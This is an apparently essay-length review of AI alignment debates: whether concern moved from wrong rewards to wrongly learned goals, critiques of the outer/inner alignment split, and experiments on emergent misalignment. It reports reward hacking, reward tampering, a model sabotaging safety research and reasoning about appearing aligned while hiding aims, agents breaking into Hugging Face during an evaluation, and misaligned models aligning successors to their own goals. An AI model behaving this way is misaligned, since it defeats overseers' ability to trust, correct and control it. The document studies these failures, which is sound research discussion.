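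Bensinger quoted the abstract of *The Value Learning Problem*, which warned that a machine might understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. Barnett replied that this missed his point. He agreed that MIRI had never expected machines to misunderstand people, but he argued that GPT-4 mattered because it usually acted on what people meant. He did not think MIRI had predicted that this would be easy.

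In his essay about MIRI, Barnett distinguished three problems: (1) getting a machine to understand human values, (2) writing down a function that scores outcomes as a person would, and (3) getting a machine to care about that function. He argued that MIRI had expected both the second and third to be hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because it was told to fill a cauldron, and called this "pretty realistic" for fiction about AI. The first difficulty he named was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He also said that designers would have to correctly connect the machine's search for actions to whatever objective it learned.

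These texts contradict any claim that MIRI feared only machines that understand but don't care. They equally contradict the idea that MIRI feared only badly written objectives, and Barnett did not claim that it did. (He called his summary of MIRI's present position a caricature and offered to correct it.)

It is less clear that GPT-4 supplies the missing function. Barnett thought developers could soon ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an objective about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. But a model that judges ordinary questions well can still fail when a powerful search looks for whatever the model rates highest, as reward models do under overoptimization. GPT-4's good behaviour shows that the problem is easier for everyday requests, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that optimizes those answers as hard as it can.

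Another participant, who said he had shared MIRI's assumptions, had expected intelligence and the pursuit of goals to develop together. He was surprised that GPT-4 seemed to understand its situation fairly well but hardly pursue long-term goals. He still expected trouble once developers built systems that did pursue such goals.

### How far to trust these memories

All these accounts date from 2023, when people could already see from GPT-4 which expectations looked foolish. Christiano thought he came out "somewhat better than other researchers" but acknowledged that his view of his own record was probably very biased. He linked to his old writing and invited readers to find mistakes in it.

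He also reported that in autumn 2018 he had put a 7.5% chance on training with short tasks, using human feedback or other easily obtained measures, producing transformative AI by 2028. He had put another 7.5% chance on it producing clever enough models by then, but with engineering problems delaying their effects. He had taken this route seriously, but he mainly expected developers to spend most of their computing power on reinforcement learning over long tasks. He told the forum that this expectation had been wrong. A reader later asked whether reasoning models, which developers train with much more reinforcement learning, had made him less wrong than he thought.

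Shah also had reasons to tell a flattering story. According to his forum profile, his doctoral work was on systems that learn to assist a person without knowing at first what the person wants, and he now works on safety at DeepMind. But he mostly describes his own errors, which makes his account more believable. He said he kept working on projects about fragile values after his views changed, partly because he needed to finish his thesis. He also warned against reading too much into papers and blog posts for machine learning researchers, because reviewers might reject work that openly mentioned general AI as its motive. If he is right, researchers worried less about side effects such as broken vases than their publications from 2018 and 2019 suggest.

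Barnett wanted recognition for noticing that the evidence had changed, so he was not neutral either. He relied mainly on quotations, which readers can check, and later conceded that he had painted alignment researchers "with a fairly broad brush". His household robot post also fits Shah's account, since it came out a few months before Shah says he became less worried about such failures.

The 2019 paper gets more credit in a related dispute. Alex Turner had argued that reward shapes a network during training but does not become the network's goal. He complained that people kept telling him they already knew this. Barnett replied that some people had made the point in 2019, after the theory of learned optimization appeared, and quoted his own keys-and-chests post as proof. Shah was confident he had understood it by late 2021, because to build almost every example of goal misgeneralization,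 his team had to predict how a model would fail to pursue its reward.

### What each cause can explain

The 2019 paper is the most likely main influence on concern about learned goals between 2019 and 2021. The timing fits, and later writers used its terms or argued with them. The worry was older than the paper, though, so the paper can't explain why it existed. Without the paper, researchers would probably have reached similar fears more slowly and given them several names.

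The success of RLHF explains more about the scenarios of 2022. Cotra's scenario needs a training method that works well enough to make Alex useful but has enough errors that Alex is rewarded for deceiving its judges. If human feedback had failed on language models, she would have needed a different scenario, while Hubinger's argument would have been much the same. RLHF mainly changed which wrong objectives researchers feared, and there is little sign that it made many of them abandon that fear before 2023.

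The growing belief that ordinary deep learning could lead to general intelligence may have mattered more than either, because both depend on it. While researchers expected to program an advanced system's goals directly, they had little reason to study which goals training would produce, or to spend years teaching networks from human comparisons. Shah's detailed account supports this explanation, but he is only one person, and nobody surveyed the field about it at the time.

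## Does the division into outer and inner alignment hold up?

Asking whether concern moved from wrong rewards to wrongly learned goals assumes that researchers can tell the two apart. They can do so easily for the camera robot and the window robot. Critics say that for more capable systems, the division sets an impossible standard and some failures fit both categories.

### Can any reward be right everywhere?

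Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, argued that outer alignment is impossible if it literally means building a physical process that gives high numbers only when good things are happening. Such a process has to run on a physical device, so it faces the tampering problem that Amodei and colleagues raised in 2016.

Penalties for tampering don't solve this if the agent plans far enough ahead. Suppose honest work earns 10 points per step. Tampering takes 100 steps and carries a penalty of 1,000 points per step, but afterwards the agent can give itself 1,000 points per step. Over 10,000 steps, honest work earns 100,000 points, while tampering earns −100,000 + 9,900 × 1,000 = 9.8 million.

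A reader raised a similar objection with the DeepMind team that reviewed threat models in 2022, pointing out that a reward based on observations will also reward an AI that fakes them. One of the team replied that requiring a reward to be right in all possible situations was far too stringent, and that they were not interested in building such a reward. The team judged feedback only on the training data, so an inspector whom a robot could fool, but never did during training, has given good feedback by their standard. The team acknowledged that, under this standard, a single wrong label can decide how a failure is classified.

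The other option is to ask how the original reward function would have scored the behaviour in the new situation. Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, starts from this test. When a system does something competent but undesirable, the failure is outer if the score would have been high and inner if it would have been low. This works for the window robot, because the inspectors would have given it no reward. But if the new situation is very different from training, even human judges may find several reasonable ways to extend the reward to it.

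These two tests can classify the same failure differently. One commenter on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment imagines a system rewarded only for answering questions correctly, which kidnaps people and forces them to ask it easy questions. This would earn a high score under the original reward, so by Ngo's first test the failure is outer. But if nothing like this happened in training, every reward the system received there was correct, so by DeepMind's test the failure is goal misgeneralization.

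### What would have prevented the failure?

Ngo next suggested classifying failures by cause, asking how much developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is outer if correcting a few data points would have been enough, and inner if the system's inductive bias towards the misbehaviour was so strong that changing the rewards would hardly have helped. This deals sensibly with the stray label, because an error that made no difference to the outcome no longer affects the classification.

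Ngo called this only a rough classification, since rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a system does. Making it precise would require tracing a behaviour back to the training examples responsible for it. The boundary also moves as methods improve. If developers learn to reward a model for its internal processing as well as its behaviour, they could prevent some failures that no reward can prevent now, and those failures would then count as outer. Ngo saw this as an advantage of his definition, because turning an inner failure into a more visible outer one is a step towards fixing it.

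He also considered systems that keep learning while people use them. If a few corrections are enough to change such a system's goals, better feedback could have prevented a bad outcome, so the failure is outer. If its goals survive many corrections, the cause probably lies earlier in training. He didn't set a cutoff between 10 corrections and 100,000, but borrowed a practical test from Christiano's work on low-stakes problems and asked whether the corrections could take effect before a catastrophe. One reader doubted that feedback would matter by then, because a very capable system could secretly disable the updates to preserve its goals.

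Even with these refinements, Ngo put reward tampering in a category of its own because neither label seemed right for it.

### Turner's argument against both halves

Christiano said on AXRP that he couldn't look at a system and say which part of it was outer alignment and which was inner. He mostly used the terms for a two-step plan in which developers first find an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that has adopted that objective and optimizes for nothing else. Turner thought both steps were extremely hard and neither was necessary.

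Turner first questioned the assumption that a reward has to express the designers' goal. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, not because she wants lifted paws but because this helps the dog learn the next step. Turner compared reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. An imperfect reward might therefore still produce a model with good goals.

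Looking for a reward that is safe to maximize might also be a mistake. Suppose developers want an AI system that makes diamonds, and they train it to find plans that a very intelligent judge expects to produce many diamonds. If they fully succeed, the system cares about the judge's verdict and has a reason to look for plans that fool the judge. Turner was 95% confident that any such judge could be fooled. A system that cared about diamonds themselves would gain nothing by fooling anyone. But Turner didn't claim to know how to train such a system, and he thought the central unsolved problem was predicting which goals a given set of rewards will produce.

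Turner's evidence against the second step came from people. The human brain has circuitry that produces reward, but people don't simply try to get as much reward as they can. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is acting on values that past rewards helped to form, and he gives up all future reward. Under the division into outer and inner alignment, his loyalty is an inner alignment failure, yet it is the sort of value that designers would like an AI system to have. Turner contrasted the soldier with a patient who had an electrode in her brain to relieve pain. It also gave her intense pleasure, and she spent whole days pressing its button and lost interest in her husband and children.

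Turner guessed that this evidence was worth about one bit, a modest update that doubles the odds. Someone who had thought good values equally likely to come from inner alignment or from its failure should now favour failure by 2 to 1. He accepted that brains and artificial networks have inductive biases that differ in important ways.

He also worried that demanding perfect behaviour could damage a model that was already good. Suppose an adversary convinces a model that cares about people that somebody is dying outside the laboratory. The model leaves without permission so that it can help, and training penalizes it. The penalty, which developers intended to make the model more obedient, may make it less willing to save a life.

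Hubinger had already conceded part of this. He wrote that the "biggest mistake" in the 2019 terminology was to presume that developers should find an aligned loss function and then train a model to optimize for it. He later gave Turner a looser definition in private. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, they want it to care about gold coins, and the reward only has to track coins well enough during training to produce such a model. Turner objected much less to this version, although they still disagreed about how much effort developers should put into making the reward hard to exploit.

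### How well do these objections hold?

A later reviewer of Turner's essay agreed that reward shapes a model without fixing its goal, but thought this made alignment harder, because it gives developers even less control over the goal a model ends up with. Turner's argument doesn't really answer this. He shows that two of the problems people were trying to solve may not need solving, but the problem he replaces them with is also unsolved.

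Turner's claim about reward also has limits. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that training was unlikely to produce a reward optimizer, which he defined as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's reply that many reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. In 2023 Turner added a note restricting his essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which make rewarded actions more likely without planning ahead. This excludes systems that use a learned model of the reward to search for high-scoring plans, such as the one guarding the diamond in the vault.

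Turner has since become less confident about language models too. In 2022 he had argued that an agent couldn't learn to value reward early in training because it wouldn't yet know what reward was. A language model has already learned about reward from its training text, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer by itself. He notes that the cheating seen so far almost always means passing a task in an unintended way, and that an Anthropic model very rarely altered its own reward function in about 33,000 trials, even when it could.

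Another contributor, writing about the same confusion, defends the two terms as names for threat models, which don't each need their own solution. Research on AI control, for example, looks for ways to get useful work safely out of a model that might have the wrong goals. If it succeeds, it will reduce the harm from inner misalignment without preventing the misalignment itself.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI systems that would learn the way human brains do, also thinks the division is an excellent place to start. But he doesn't expect one solution for outer alignment and a separate one for inner alignment. Developers could use tools for seeing what a model is thinking both to give better rewards and to check which goal the model has learned.

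Byrnes also found a case in which more inner alignment makes things worse. The systems he studies contain a part that learns to predict how much reward each plan will bring, and they choose plans that it rates highly. Hacking into the reward system would bring an enormous reward, so a more accurate predictor will rate that plan more highly. This makes the system more likely to carry it out, which its designers don't want. Yet by the usual definition the system's inner alignment has improved, because its judgements match the reward more closely.

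### A different pair of problems

To avoid arguments about what counts as inner or outer, Daniel Dewey proposed two problems in *My understanding of the alignment problem* that concern only how models behave in different situations. In evaluation breakdown, a model's behaviour becomes too sophisticated for its evaluators to follow, so it can be rated highly by hiding bad results and controlling what the evaluators see. In high-level distribution shift, the basic workings of the world stay the same, so the model remains competent, but the broader situation changes and the model's behaviour becomes harmful. For example, a model that maximizes a company's growth might keep doing so during a national emergency.

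A reader called Richard objected that the second category misses the main danger, which is that a model might stay in one environment and become more intelligent until it realizes it could turn against its developers. Dewey replied that this case still fits, because either the model behaved harmfully in training and nobody recognized the harm, or training never included a similar enough situation. Richard answered that on this definition every catastrophe is a distribution shift, since no catastrophe happened in training. He compared it to explaining why humans are dangerous by saying that they now live in different places from their ancestors, which is true of most dangerous people even though the danger comes from how they think.

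Dewey's categories make it easier to agree on what happened, because nobody has to know what a model's goal is. But they don't distinguish the robot that drives into walls from the one that heads for the window unless someone also checks whether the system is still competent.

### When a bad reward spreads

Recent experiments have produced a failure that is harder to classify as outer or inner misalignment. Training on bad data led models to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained them to.

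Betley and colleagues published the best-known example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on the 6,000 examples already mentioned, in which an assistant gives a user insecure code without pointing out the flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

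In a control experiment, the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Training on answers with the same flawed code did not make the model misbehave more widely, so the flaws alone weren't responsible for the first model's behavior. One plausible explanation is that the first model learned to act like the sort of assistant that would secretly harm its users.

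Betley and colleagues had deliberately chosen harmful examples. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pre-trained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from the company's training of Claude, choosing ones where they knew cheating would work.

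The model learned to cheat, and its scores on every test of wider misbehaviour rose at about the same time. When researchers asked it to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. About half of its responses to questions about its goals included private reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Nobody had trained it to do either. Ordinary training on human feedback then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with software tools.

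The researchers prevented most of this without correcting any rewards, by adding a line to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. They favour the explanation that, without this line, the model had learned to associate cheating with being a bad AI system in general. Because they taught the model about cheating and picked tasks vulnerable to it, the experiment shows that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour but not how often it does.

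Both labels fit this case. The tests gave full marks to programs that didn't do the task, which is specification gaming by DeepMind's standard. But no test rewarded the model for sabotaging safety research, so the later behaviour looks like goal misgeneralization. DeepMind's scheme allows for both causes at once, though here the specification gaming led to the misgeneralization.

Ngo's question about causes doesn't settle whether the failure was outer or inner either. Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour, so correct rewards would have prevented the failure, which makes it outer. But the added line prevented most of the harm while leaving all the wrong rewards in place, so how the model generalized mattered just as much. A developer could have reduced the harm by repairing the tests, as a focus on outer alignment would suggest, or by adding the line, as a focus on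 inner alignment might.

During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their work was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This behavior could come from training that rewarded exploiting the scorer or from a habit that was harmless in training, and the finding alone isn't enough to tell which.

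### Have researchers met only the easy versions?

In late 2025 Hubinger used the division in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* to assess how much the field had learned. He described outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of making sure models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. Neither description requires a mesa-optimizer. He thought current models were mostly well aligned, but that this was little evidence about the difficult cases.

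On his account, developers haven't really encountered the outer problem yet. A transcript of a model's work may be so long that a person needs help reading it, but the person can still understand what the model did. The inner problem has appeared, in models that only pretend to be aligned and in models that learn to cheat and then misbehave more widely. But researchers could easily confirm that these models were misaligned, because the models often wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning and fell for invented scenarios designed to tempt them. When developers can see a failure, they can try a remedy and check whether it worked.

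Hubinger gave two reasons to expect harder versions. First, models are getting better at recognizing when they're being tested. Second, a language model can imitate many characters, so training tends to select those that do well. A weak model can't convincingly imitate a superintelligent AI, so it does better as a simpler character, perhaps modelled on the crude villains of science fiction. A stronger model could play a more capable and secretive character. In early 2024 he had put the chance of a catastrophe from training that accidentally selects misaligned characters at 10–15%, below his figure for reinforcement learning on long tasks. He had since lowered his estimate for pre-training alone from 5–10% to 1–5%.

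One critic replied that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls down. If today's model is aligned, it can help supervise the next, slightly smarter one, and so on. The critic also doubted that training would select superhuman villains, because the training text contains no examples of real superintelligence. Developers also don't have to rely on behaviour alone, since simple detectors that read a model's internal activity had been very good at spotting deception in the deliberately corrupted models of *Sleeper Agents*.

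Hubinger agreed that using each model to supervise the next was the main hope. But he worried that a misaligned model wouldn't need to take over the world itself. If developers used it for safety research, it could sabotage the work and align its successor to its own goals, and a later model could act on them. He said Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch alignment problems. He expected the gap between one model and the next to widen, because capabilities were growing exponentially.

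Another participant disputed that last point, arguing that whether progress looks exponential depends on the units. Suppose a model completes one-hour tasks half the time, and its successor completes two-hour tasks half the time. If a two-hour task splits into two independent one-hour tasks, the older model completes it 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. The same is true for every later doubling, so the gap between each model and its successor stays constant. Hubinger answered that not every task splits up like this, and that overseeing a smarter system may be one that doesn't.
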